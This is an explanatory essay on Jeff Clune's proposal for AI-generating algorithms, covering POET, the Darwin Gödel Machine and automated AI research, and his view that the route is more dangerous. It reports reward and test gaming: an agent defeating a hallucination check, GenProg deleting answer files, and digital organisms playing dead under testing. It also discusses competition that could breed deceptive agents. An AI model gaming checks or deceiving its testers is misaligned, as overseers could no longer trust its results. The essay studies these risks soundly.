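# Jeff Clune's proposal for AI-generating algorithms and the dangers Clune sees in it

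## What Clune proposed in 2019

An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, learns how to produce general AI with as little human design as possible. In 2019, the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed building one as an alternative to assembling general AI by hand. In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) uses "general AI" for AI roughly as smart as humans or smarter, which others call artificial general intelligence (AGI), and declines to define intelligence further. He argued that this route might be the fastest, but called it more dangerous than the usual one, partly because its makers would have less control over alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what its makers or humanity want.

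Clune earned two degrees in philosophy and then a doctorate in computer science. His research combines evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by varying candidates and selecting among them, with deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. When he wrote the paper, he was at Uber AI Labs, which he had helped to found. *Jeff Clune CV* lists later posts at OpenAI (2020 to 2022) and the University of British Columbia (since 2021). Since January 2026 he has been a co-founder of Recursive, a company working on self-improving AI.

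### Building the parts, learning them, or copying a brain

Clune calls the ordinary way of doing AI research the manual path. In its first phase, researchers discover the building blocks of intelligence. Most machine-learning papers introduce or refine a single block, such as a way of wiring a network or a kind of memory. In the second phase, someone has to combine all the blocks into one machine. People rarely mention this phase, which Clune calls Herculean. A block that works well with some components may fail with others, and a system of dozens or hundreds of opaque, interacting parts would be very hard to debug. The most ambitious combinations he could cite in 2019 joined between six and thirteen blocks. Finishing the second phase might take an effort like the Apollo programme, whereas scientists are rewarded for working in small teams that publish a few papers a year.

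An AI-GA would learn the building blocks instead. Clune lists several dozen that people had invented by hand, from attention mechanisms to planning algorithms, and suggests that a learning process could find each of them or something better. He cites the precedent of Darwinian evolution, a very simple process that produced the human brain.

He also describes a "mimic path", on which neuroscientists try to rebuild an animal brain in as much detail as they can. Henry Markram's Blue Brain project is the best-known attempt. Clune thinks this path is unlikely to be the first to produce general AI because it takes no shortcuts. It would simulate a column of neocortex even if a simpler network could do the same work. Its followers also want to understand brains for their own sake, so he sets it aside.

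The line between the manual path and an AI-GA is not sharp. Researchers building an AI-GA would still choose some ingredients, such as the kind of artificial neuron, and Clune bets only that they would have fewer to find. He adds that if the manual path turned out to need just a few basic principles, with everything else learned from them, it would look more like an AI-GA. This makes it hard to judge which approach succeeded, since a success on the manual path that needed few enough principles could also count as a success for AI-GAs.

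### The Three Pillars

Clune divides the work into Three Pillars, one for each thing researchers usually design themselves: the network's architecture, its learning algorithm and the environments it trains in.

A network's architecture is the pattern in which its units connect. To automate its design, a search algorithm proposes many patterns, trains networks built on them and keeps the best. Architecture was the most studied pillar in 2019, and automatic search had already beaten human designers on CIFAR and ImageNet, two highly competitive tests of image classification. *Getting AI to create itself* (Heaven, 2021) describes one such result, a 2018 image-recognition network from Esteban Real and colleagues at Google, but also reports that those early searches only rearranged pieces that people had already invented.

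The pillar of learning algorithms relies on meta-learning, which means training a system to get better at learning new tasks. One method, Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning (MAML), keeps a standard learning rule and searches for starting weights that let the rule learn any task in a given family in a few steps. Other researchers train a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over through time, on many tasks that each require learning. The activity then comes to work as a learning algorithm, even while the weights stay fixed. By 2019, networks of this kind could balance exploring against using what they had already found, but only in simple reinforcement-learning tasks, where an agent learns by trial and error from a score. These methods required a lot of computation, and a person still had to choose the tasks.

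That remaining choice falls under the pillar that Clune considered the hardest and least studied, which is generating the training environments. The generator would have to produce the worlds or data a learner trains on, the reward function that defines success in each, and a sensible order for them. Nobody knows which environments would turn an untrained network into a general intelligence, and the right order may depend on what the learner can already do. Researchers had made a start with self-play, in which a system trains against copies of itself and so always meets an opponent of about its own strength. Self-play had worked very well in Go and the video game Dota. But the world around the players never changes, and Clune points out that no amount of training on Go will produce an agent that can drive or write poetry.

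### Why not reward intelligence directly?

Clune thinks the obvious plan, rewarding the generator for environments that raise the learner's score on a measure of intelligence, would probably fail even with a good measure. The plan also requires a definition of intelligence, which philosophers and scientists have failed for centuries to agree on.

For most of the search, the measure would give no signal. Clune borrows an illustration from Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman, two of his colleagues at Uber, of trying to breed human-level intelligence from bacteria by selecting those that do best on IQ tests. Every candidate would score the same until one had roughly the mind of a child. Worse, the measure may be deceptive, meaning that the changes that raise the score soonest lead to a dead end. Clune's example is the microwave oven, which came out of work on radar. Rewarding engineers for heating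 food a little faster each year would not have produced it.

In what Clune calls the target-task approach, the generator produces whatever training makes a learner good at one chosen task. He expects this to be useful when the learner is already close to being able to do the task. For general AI he prefers the open-ended approach, which uses a search process meant to keep producing new and interesting things without a fixed end point. Here it would produce ever more challenges together with agents that solve them, in the hope that general AI eventually appears among the solutions. Evolution worked this way. Gazelles created a niche for cheetahs, and cheetahs created one for the microorganisms that live inside them. Clune says we will know intelligence when we see it, so this approach doesn't require anyone to define it in advance.

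Being an AI-GA and being open-ended are still separate properties. An AI-GA could be set the target of passing the Turing test and stop once it passed. An open-ended algorithm could produce new music forever without ever producing general AI. The music example also exposes a gap in the argument, because escaping a misleading signal does not by itself lead a search towards intelligence, and evolution is the only recorded case in which it did.

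### POET, a small working example

Clune's evidence that a program can invent its own challenges came mostly from one system, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET). Wang, Lehman and colleagues, with Clune and Stanley as senior authors, tested it in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) on a simulated two-legged walker crossing two-dimensional obstacle courses. The walker gains points for moving forward and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved when the walker reaches the far end with a score of at least 230.

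1. Start with flat ground and a neural network with random weights, and train the network to walk there.
2. Once the walker on some course scores 200, copy that course and alter the copy at random, with a wider gap, perhaps, or a taller stump.
3. Throw the copy away if a walker scores below 50 on it (too hard) or above 300 (too easy). Among the rest, favour courses unlike the existing ones.
4. Put a copy of the best available walker on each new course and train it there, while training continues on the old courses.
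5. At intervals, try the walkers on one another's courses, and replace the resident wherever a visitor does better.

Suppose a walker has reached a score of 310 on flat ground (the scores in this example are invented, but the thresholds are real). POET makes three altered copies of the course. On a copy with barely noticeable bumps, the walker scores 304, which is too high, so POET discards that copy. On one with a wide gap, the walker falls at once and scores −80, which is too low, so POET discards that copy too. On one with low stumps, it scores 140, so POET keeps the course. If a walker from a rougher course then scores 165 on the stumps, POET assigns that walker to the stump course instead and trains it there.

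Transferring walkers between courses mattered a great deal. In one run, the walker on flat ground had settled into a half-kneeling shuffle, which was good enough there. At iteration 400, POET made a copy of the course with small stumps added. The shuffling walker kept tripping on them, and over several hundred iterations it learned to stand up and jump. At iteration 1,175, POET moved the upright walker back to the flat course. Given the same amount of computation, the upright gait reached a score of 349 and the kneeling one 309. When Wang and colleagues switched off transfers in three further runs, POET solved none of the courses in their hardest category.

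They also trained new walkers directly on three of the courses that POET had invented and solved, with five attempts at each. The best scores were 17.9, 39.6 and 13.6. The walkers had learned to move forward and then freeze at the first serious obstacle, because standing still avoids the penalty for falling. This is a very small example of what Clune calls deception. Walkers trained on a hand-built sequence of gradually harder courses did better, often solving the easiest category of targets, but they also failed on the harder ones.

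These comparisons favour POET somewhat. The test courses were ones that POET had happened to reach, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot guarantee reaching a target chosen beforehand. The hand-built sequence received as many training steps as POET had used on the target's own line of ancestors, which excludes the steps used on other branches. So the experiment supports the claim that detours find solutions that direct training misses, but it provides much less evidence that undirected search is an efficient way to reach a specific goal, such as general AI.

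### Environments of every kind

POET could vary only gaps, stumps, stairs and roughness, so it would never produce a door or a game of chess, however long it ran. Clune wanted a way to describe any possible learning environment, and called such an encoding Darwin Complete, by analogy with "Turing complete", the term for a system that can carry out any computation.

Clune's candidate in 2019 was the Generative Teaching Network, a neural network that makes training data for another network. *Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) describes two nested loops. In the inner loop, the generator turns random noise into artificial examples, and a new learner trains on them for a few steps. In the outer loop, the learner is tested on real data, and its error, traced back mathematically through its whole training, shows how to adjust the generator. With handwritten digits,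 the generator produced images that people mostly could not recognise, yet by Clune's account a learner trained on them learned to read real digits four times faster than one trained on the real images.

This is a target-task result, though, meaning that the learner had a fixed test to pass, and the experiments dealt almost entirely with classifying images. A recurrent network could in theory generate a whole virtual world, including smells, but a search might not find the useful worlds among the useless ones. Clune conceded that the encoding might be too expressive to search, and that researchers might do better to confine the generator to a physics simulator.

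### What should the generator be rewarded for?

Clune wrote that he did not know what should count as a good environment if nobody can reward the generator for producing intelligence. He thought that finding an answer might make both open-ended search and general AI possible. He tentatively suggested rewarding an environment on two conditions. First, agents from earlier environments should learn to perform well in it faster than agents starting from scratch, which rules out challenges that have nothing in common with any others. Second, the agents should make learning progress there, which rules out environments that are trivial or impossibly hard.

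Clune gives a counterexample in one of his later lectures, *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*. An agent reciting pi to ever more decimal places could make progress forever without doing anything interestingly new. Formulas for novelty also fail. An agent rewarded for reaching new states may sit in front of a television showing static, since every frame is new, and an agent rewarded for new movements twitches endlessly. Both are cases of objective hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without doing what it was meant to reward.

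Clune and his collaborators have since used foundation models to judge what is interesting. These are large models trained on broad data that can be put to many tasks, such as language models. Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023), in *OMNI*, reasoned that such models have learned a sense of what people find interesting from the enormous amount people have written. Faldor, Cully and colleagues (2024), in *OMNI-EPIC*, also had the model write each new environment, including its reward function, as computer code, which gives a second candidate for a Darwin Complete encoding. They confined this first version to a single physics simulator and described it as a step towards Darwin Completeness. In 2019 Clune had written of an algorithm that bootstraps itself "from scratch", although he allowed that a generator might draw on the internet. A generator that relies on human writing to judge what is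 interesting depends heavily on that exception.

### What the name covers

Clune insists that AI-GAs are not "an evolutionary approach", even though evolution is his main inspiration. The outer process that improves the learners could use gradients, the standard tool of deep learning, or a statistical search method instead of mutation and selection. He also rejects the label for a tactical reason, because many machine-learning researchers had written off evolutionary methods and he did not want them to dismiss his idea by association. It is understandable that people kept using the label, since POET mutates its courses and trains its walkers with a method called evolution strategies, but Wang and colleagues note that other reinforcement-learning algorithms could do the training.

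AI-generating algorithms are now more commonly called "self-improving AI", and Clune treats the two terms as synonyms in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*. Self-improving AI changes its own code, training or design to perform better, and the improvement is recursive when each step helps to make the next. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, connects current discussion of the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity could also design better machines, and so set off an "intelligence explosion". The 2019 definition is broader because it includes fixed programs inside which something intelligent develops. POET similarly improves its walkers and courses without changing its own code. Clune's later work, in which language models write the code of new AI agents,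 is closer to the machine Good described.

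## Whether this is the fastest route to general AI

Clune's first reason for expecting an AI-GA to be the fastest route to general AI is the history of machine learning. Researchers usually start by programming a system by hand. When that proves too hard, they hand-build some components and let a learning algorithm work out how to use them. Once they have enough data and computing power, they have the algorithm learn the whole system. Clune's clearest example is computer vision, where early hand-written programs worked badly. Researchers then designed detectors for edges, textures and objects, and trained a learning algorithm to use them. From about 2012, networks that learned their own detectors did better and adapted to a much wider range of visual tasks. Clune expects learned designs to replace hand-made ones for learning systems too.

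The example supports a weaker claim than Clune needs. Learned detectors replaced hand-made ones, but people still designed the networks and labelled the images. By 2019, automatic search had begun to replace human design of the networks, but people still chose what the networks learned from.

His other reasons are more practical. An AI-GA would need an extraordinary amount of computation by 2019 standards, but it could easily use more as it became available, and Clune cites Richard Sutton's observation that simple methods which exploit massive computing power tend to do best in the long run. A small team could also start work at once on an algorithm that might produce general AI, while on the manual path nobody can do that until someone organises the enormous job of combining the parts. Finally, Darwinian evolution has already produced general intelligence once, so this is the only approach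 Clune is certain can work.

In 2019 Clune called the manual and AI-GA paths "roughly equally promising". He thought on balance that an AI-GA would probably come first, but said he was highly uncertain. He also expected the manual path to produce better and more useful systems in the near to middle term, as hand-designed detectors had in vision before 2012. By 2021 he said more firmly that the AI-GA path would ultimately be faster. He gave no date, so even a long lead for the manual path wouldn't refute his prediction.

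### How much does evolution prove?

Evolution's success doesn't show that researchers could get enough computing power to repeat it. Clune calls the computation that nature used "unfathomable" and leaves open how researchers could keep what mattered and drop the rest. Nobody knows which parts of the process a simulation could leave out, or therefore how much computation it would need. The amount might be quite modest if a few abstract features of evolution were enough, but it would be prohibitive if the simulation had to include most of the chemistry.

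Earth's history is also weak evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence, because of a selection effect. Anyone who asks the question lives on a planet where evolution did produce it. If Earth was lucky, a rerun with the same amount of computation would probably fail.

Rohin Shah raised a related worry in 2019, when he reviewed the paper for the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of AI safety research. He thought the agenda was a natural one to pursue as computing power grew. But he suspected the work would be harder than it looked, because researchers would have to simulate most of the environments, and he thought the complexity of the real world had mattered a great deal in producing human intelligence.

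### Where language models fit

The most capable AI systems since 2019 came from a route that Clune's paper did not treat as the main contender. Companies took one network design, trained ever larger versions of it on text that people had written, and then trained those models further on human feedback and on problems with answers that could be checked.

This weakens one of Clune's arguments. He expected the manual path to fail because dozens or hundreds of building blocks would be too hard to combine. The transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, combines perhaps half a dozen entries from his own list, including attention, skip connections and layer normalisation. The laboratories did become very large, much as he thought the manual path would require, but combining the building blocks has so far been far easier than he feared.

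It is harder to say which path should get the credit for language models. People designed the transformer and its training algorithm and assembled the data, which is the manual path. Yet language models learned nearly everything they can do, which fits Clune's view of history. They can also pick up a new task from a few examples in their input while their weights stay fixed. This resembles the meta-learning that Clune hoped to get from recurrent networks, although nobody set up a separate outer loop to produce it. Language models differ most from an AI-GA in their training environments, which came from material that billions of people had already written instead of a generator that invents challenges.

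Language models therefore don't fit neatly into either path. But on speed, they are more evidence against the 2019 forecast than for it, because a hand-designed recipe trained on human data got much further in seven years than any system that generated its own challenges from nothing. This is consistent with Clune's forecast that the manual path would lead in the near term, but that forecast doesn't explain why an AI-GA should still overtake it. The best answer now available is that language models can do some of the work an AI-GA needs.

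### Language models as parts of an AI-GA

Clune and his collaborators took up that possibility early. OMNI used a language model to judge which tasks were interesting, and OMNI-EPIC used one to write new environments as code. OMNI-EPIC keeps an archive of the tasks that agents have mastered or failed, which the language model uses to propose the next one. This automates part of the training-environments pillar, within one physics simulator. People still design the agents' architecture and learning algorithm.

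In Automated Design of Agentic Systems, Shengran Hu, Cong Lu and Clune turned from environments to agents. An agent here is a language model plus the code that determines what tools it has and how it approaches a task. One agent, the "meta-agent", writes the code for new agents, tests them on a benchmark and uses the results to write better ones. The meta-agent never changes, and the new agents don't write the next ones, however good they become.

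The Darwin Gödel Machine removes that restriction. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026), with Clune as a senior author, describe it in *Darwin Gödel Machine* as a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only when it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so the Darwin Gödel Machine tests each change instead.

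The process starts with one simple agent, made up of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from 2024, and two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favors agents that score high and agents with few working offspring, but any agent in the archive can be picked. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code to add it. The resulting child attempts ten coding tasks. The system discards children that can no longer edit code and archives the rest, even those that did worse than their parents. It gives the better ones more tasks. A run lasts 80 rounds and makes one new agent in each.

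Zhang and colleagues ran this on two benchmarks. The tasks are to fix real bugs reported in open-source projects (SWE-bench) and to write short programs in several programming languages (Polyglot).

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench (up to 200 tasks) | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot (the 50 tasks used in the search) | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot (full benchmark) | 14.2% | 30.7% |

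The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on the full Polyglot benchmark is to be expected after picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks, and the SWE-bench score may be somewhat too high for the same reason. But the gains are not just luck or overfitting. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in that run, compared with 14.2% for the first agent. When Zhang and colleagues switched to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the evolved code scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original code scored 19.0%.

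The changes were ordinary software engineering. Agents learned to view a file by line instead of all at once, make several attempts at a task, and have a model choose the best one.

Two comparison runs tested whether the design mattered. In one, the original agent made all the modifications, as in Automated Design of Agentic Systems. The agents it produced improved at first, but the gains soon tapered off. The other run kept no archive and always built on the latest working version, so one bad change made later progress harder. Both did worse than the full system on both benchmarks. The best SWE-bench agent descended from agents that had scored below their own parents, at rounds 4 and 56, and a search that kept only improvements would have discarded them. This is better evidence for Clune's argument about detours than POET's obstacle courses are, because the runs had a target chosen in advance.

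However, the Darwin Gödel Machine could not change the language model's weights or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and people chose the benchmarks. So, strictly speaking, it automates none of the Three Pillars. It redesigns the code around a network, which is closest to the pillar of architectures, but not the network itself, its learning algorithm or its training environments. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks. The resulting agent matched the best open-source agent designed by people, but not the best proprietary ones, and new models have since made the gain look small. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, models went from low single digits on SWE-bench to nearly full marks in two years. Improving the underlying model, which the Darwin Gödel Machine could not do, mattered more than improving the code around it.

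For safety, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with strict time limits and little network access. They monitored the changes, and the archive let them trace where each one came from. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the coding runs. In a separate experiment, they set the system to reduce how often a language model made things up. One agent hacked this objective, scoring well by defeating the check for made-up output without fixing the problem.

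### Recursive's first results

The next step is to automate changes to how models are trained. *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026), from Clune's company Recursive, reports results from a system that proposes an idea, implements it, runs the experiment and uses the outcome to decide what to try next. Recursive tested the system in three settings.

In the first, the system had five minutes on one graphics chip (GPU) to train a small language model as well as possible. The score is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. The previous best came from a public project in which dozens of people and hundreds of their AI agents worked together. Recursive removed some minor hacks that exploited the scoring from that solution and measured it at 0.9372. Its own system reached 0.9109. It also reached 0.9344 when started from a deliberately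 basic program that scored 1.059, although the company acknowledges that the training data of the models it used may already have included many of the public techniques.

The second setting was a race to train a small language model to a fixed standard, and the system cut the record from 79.7 seconds to 77.5. Amazon, which is supplying Recursive with computing, correctly says in a press release that this beat a two-year human record, but the saving is under 3%. The third setting involved 235 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on these chips. The system raised the average score from 0.699 to 0.754 on a scale where 1.0 is the estimated best possible, closing 18% of the gap to that estimate.

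The language-model experiments automate more of Clune's programme than the Darwin Gödel Machine did. The system changed the network's architecture, its memory for recent text and the algorithm that adjusts its weights, so it worked on two of Clune's pillars, architectures and learning algorithms, together. The kernel work made computation faster but didn't fall under any pillar. None of the three settings involved generating environments. People chose the goals and measures, supplied the starting code, and picked problems with quick experiments and clear scores, where hacks are fairly easy to spot.

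Other groups have had similar success under such conditions. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that tested each idea from a language model in a real experiment. The search found a method for the later stage of a model's training that scored 69.4%, against 48.0% for a standard method. It is less clear whether such methods carry over to full-scale training. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models on a version of the speed race, some lasting eight days. The company says it has no strong conviction that the resulting methods would scale.

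Recursive doesn't claim to have achieved recursive self-improvement either. In an interview about its plans, *AI that improves itself indefinitely*, the company says that nobody has yet, and that using AI to make some other system better is "just improvement".

### AI research inside the large laboratories

The large AI companies are also automating their research, though they didn't start from Clune's programme. By May 2026, Anthropic's model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company added to its main codebase. Engineers were each merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, a figure that Anthropic says almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a standard exercise, Claude has to make a small model train faster. It achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025 and about a 52-fold speedup in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach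 a fourfold speedup.

Claude also did well on a more open problem, how to get a weak model to supervise a stronger one. Two researchers spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

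Choosing what to work on is still mostly a human job. Anthropic tested Claude's judgement on 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. On 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The second figure seems the better guide to whether Claude could replace a good researcher, since the first set consists entirely of human mistakes.

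METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since tried to measure the overall effect. It spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

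These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning in full. Salvaggio adds that the company was then about to sell shares to the public. Still, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

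Cotra (2026) draws a much stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But the acceleration may not compound, because when one part of a process speeds up, the slower parts limit the overall pace. Anthropic already reports that human review of code has become a bottleneck.

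The evidence for Clune's claim about speed is mixed. It supports his expectation that learned systems would take over the building of learned systems. But the learned systems at Anthropic are speeding up the manual path, and they became good enough to do so through that path. If they eventually design their successors without human help, the manual path will have turned into an AI-GA, and it will no longer make much sense to ask which of the two was faster. None of this shows that open-ended search beats ordinary engineering with the same models.

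The remaining gap is close to the one Clune identified in 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are rising fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original measurements showed the length of task that leading models can complete, counted in the time a person would need, doubling every four months, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the tests useful. Although such tests differ somewhat from training environments, inventing either requires judging which challenges are worth setting, and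 Clune's pillar of training environments depends on automating that judgement.

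## Why Clune thinks this route is more dangerous

Near the end of the 2019 paper, Clune focuses on the hazards he thinks an AI-GA adds or makes worse. He sets aside whether anyone should build general AI, because that question applies to every route.

### A start that nobody notices

An AI-GA is by definition an attempt to set off a runaway process that ends in something more intelligent than people. Clune calls this the largest ethical concern unique to the path. An AI-GA may need several ingredients at once, so progress could be sudden, whereas many AI researchers expect it to be slow and predictable. A team could run almost the right combination and get nothing of interest, then add the last ingredient and, on the same computers, start a process that keeps going. The team might realise only afterwards which experiment had started it. In some science fiction, a scientist starts an experiment,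 goes to sleep and wakes to find that it has created sentient life. Clune considers that story "far more conceivable" on this path than on the manual one.

He thought this was unlikely to happen soon and expected to see signs of substantial progress first. But he couldn't rule out a large jump when nobody thought an AI-GA was close.

By contrast, Clune wrote that no amount of computation spent training a computer to recognise images, play Go or generate text would suddenly make it sentient. Nobody has shown that a language model is sentient, but the contrast no longer holds for intelligence, since systems that first learned to generate text now write most of Anthropic's new code. But getting there took years of ever larger models, which fits his view that the manual path gives more warning.

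### Values that nobody chose

Clune also expects an AI-GA's values to be less likely to match ours, because its makers have less control than people who build a machine piece by piece. The conditions most likely to produce general AI might also produce dangerous values. If researchers copy evolution and make agents compete to survive, an agent that deceives or attacks its rivals may leave more copies than one that doesn't, so the process could favour deceit and violence without the designers intending it. Some organisations would also have a reason to build competitive worlds deliberately if these were a faster way to produce general AI, or if people believed they were.

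Nobody has shown that fierce competition is faster. In POET, Clune's main working example, walkers compete only for places on obstacle courses and can't harm one another.

For evidence that designers misjudge their own incentives, Clune points to a collection of researchers' anecdotes that he helped to edit. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, report these cases among others:

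- In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved into tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted to keep moving.
- A program called GenProg evolved repairs for faulty software. In one experiment, it scored each candidate on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which sat in text files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare against, the test gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all the others.
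- Charles Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied itself faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the inputs used in the test and stop copying there, in effect playing dead. When Ofria made the test inputs match the normal ones, they evolved to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so that some slipped through.

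These cases do not show how often such things happen, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They are also weak evidence about capable systems. Ofria's organisms were short programs with no concept of a tester or a test, and selection kept the ones that passed. The researchers were eventually able to fix all three problems because they noticed them and could easily rerun the experiments. A more capable system might be harder to catch, and one mistake might do much more harm, but the anecdotes can't settle either question.

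These examples also don't show that AI-GAs are worse than other systems. Sims and the GenProg researchers each used a fixed score for a chosen goal, as ordinary AI training does, and only Ofria's organisms evolved without one.

### Why indirect incentives are harder to steer

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, explain why open-ended search might be harder to control than ordinary training. They separate three levels:

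- The **ideal objective** is what the experimenter really wants, including that nobody gets hurt.
- The **explicit incentives** are the pressures that the algorithm actually applies.
- The **agent incentives** are what the resulting agents pursue, if they are able to learn.

In ordinary training, the explicit incentive nearly always translates the ideal objective directly. Someone who wants an accurate image classifier rewards accuracy. This can still go wrong, as when a robot vacuum cleaner that earns points for collecting dirt punctures its own bag to collect the same dirt again, but the designer can see which part of the score to change. In an open-ended search, the explicit incentive is only a guess at which conditions will eventually produce something the designer wants. Ecoffet and colleagues compare the designer to the regulator of an economy. If thousands of generations of competition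 produce an unwanted trait, there may be no single rule to correct.

They use human evolution as a test case, supposing for the sake of argument that its ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. The explicit incentive was to survive and reproduce, which includes neither intelligence nor benefit to anyone, yet intelligence appeared. The agent incentives, such as hunger and sexual desire, were different again. They led people's ancestors to eat and have children, but they no longer match survival and reproduction closely. People use contraception, and in rich countries more of them die from obesity or drug addiction than from starvation.

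Many alignment researchers treat such gaps as failures. They fear that a powerful system with a slightly wrong goal will pursue it to a disastrous extreme, as in the thought experiment of an AI that turns the planet into paperclips. Ecoffet and colleagues reply that humans did well by departing from evolution's incentive. Reason evolved because it helped people survive, but people also used it to question their desires and to build societies that value justice, love and creativity. A society devoted entirely to reproduction would discard most of that as inefficient. If an explicit incentive is only a crude stand-in for what the designer wants, it may be better for the agents to depart from it.

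This is less reassuring than it sounds, because we are the ones who departed from what evolution rewarded, and we are also the ones judging that it went well. The makers of an AI-GA would be in evolution's position. An AI that outgrew its incentives might approve of its new values as much as we approve of ours, and those values could still be terrible for us. Ecoffet and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They suggest that agents might be more likely to reach moral judgements like ours if moral realism is true, meaning that ethical claims can be objectively correct, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

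Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders turned wolves into dogs, and others bred tame foxes in only 30 generations. But an attempt to increase honey production led to "killer bees", and cane toads released in Australia to eat a pest failed to control it and did great ecological damage. The breeders chose individual animals for a trait they could see, whereas the bees and toads spread through ecosystems that nobody controlled. An AI-GA could resemble either case, depending on how well its makers can observe and contain it.

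### Two experiments on control

Ecoffet and colleagues proposed studying these questions in small systems before the answers become urgent. In one experiment, researchers would run an open-ended search for a fixed time, copy it, and continue each copy with different random numbers. If the copies ended up alike, their shared history would have largely fixed the outcome by the time of the copying. If they diverged widely, chance would matter a lot, and nobody could predict the outcome from the starting conditions.

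Biologists had already done something similar with *E. coli*, restarting evolution from samples frozen at different dates. They found that the ability to feed on citrate had become more likely to evolve over time because of earlier mutations. Ferguson and Lalejini (2026), in *Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments*, explain how to do this in software. If the original run lasted 1,000 generations, researchers might load the population saved at generation 300 and run it for another 700 generations, many times. The share of those runs that reach the outcome shows how likely it had become by generation 300. Researchers then repeat this from later generations to find when the odds changed.

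In Ferguson and Lalejini's example, which evolves computer programs, a population's chance of solving the problem could rise without a rise in its score. This matters for Clune's worry about a sudden start, because people who watched only the score could miss that something important was approaching. But Ferguson and Lalejini want to explain why searches succeed or fail, and the earlier software studies they list are about how traits evolve, not whether a designer can control the result. The method also takes a lot of computation, and it suits only outcomes that are safe to produce repeatedly.

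The other experiment, "selective discovery", would test whether a search can find what its designers want without ever trying anything they have forbidden. In one version, a program that evolves pictures would have to produce good pictures of everything on one list without ever discovering a good picture of anything on another. A simpler version would look for as many new ways for a robot to move as possible, without testing any that make it hit a wall.

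Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022), in *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, came close to the simpler version. Their six-legged robot builds up a collection of different ways to walk. Before it tries a new movement, a learned model predicts where the robot will end up. The method gives each position *s* a safety score:

ε(*s*) = (*d*(*s*) − β) / (*d*max − β)

Here *d*(*s*) is the distance from the position to the nearest danger, *d*max is the largest such distance encountered, and β is a safety margin. Under the basic rule, the robot tries a movement only if the predicted score is above zero. For example, with a margin of 0.2 metres and a largest distance of 2.2 metres, a movement that should end 1.2 metres from a wall scores 0.5, so the robot may try it. One that should end 0.1 metres away scores −0.05, so the robot rejects it. If the robot strays into danger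 anyway, it switches to a movement that should bring it back.

The robot learned a full collection of walking skills in a space with obstacles, without needing to be reset. But Lim and colleagues supplied a map of the dangerous areas, and the model only had to predict positions. Nobody can draw such a map for an AI-GA, since the forbidden outcomes would include agents that deceive their testers. The recovery rule also allows for mistakes, which are tolerable when a robot enters the wrong part of a room but not when one failure could be catastrophic.

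Nobody appears to have run either experiment on a recent open-ended system built from language models, with safety as the question.

### A larger black box

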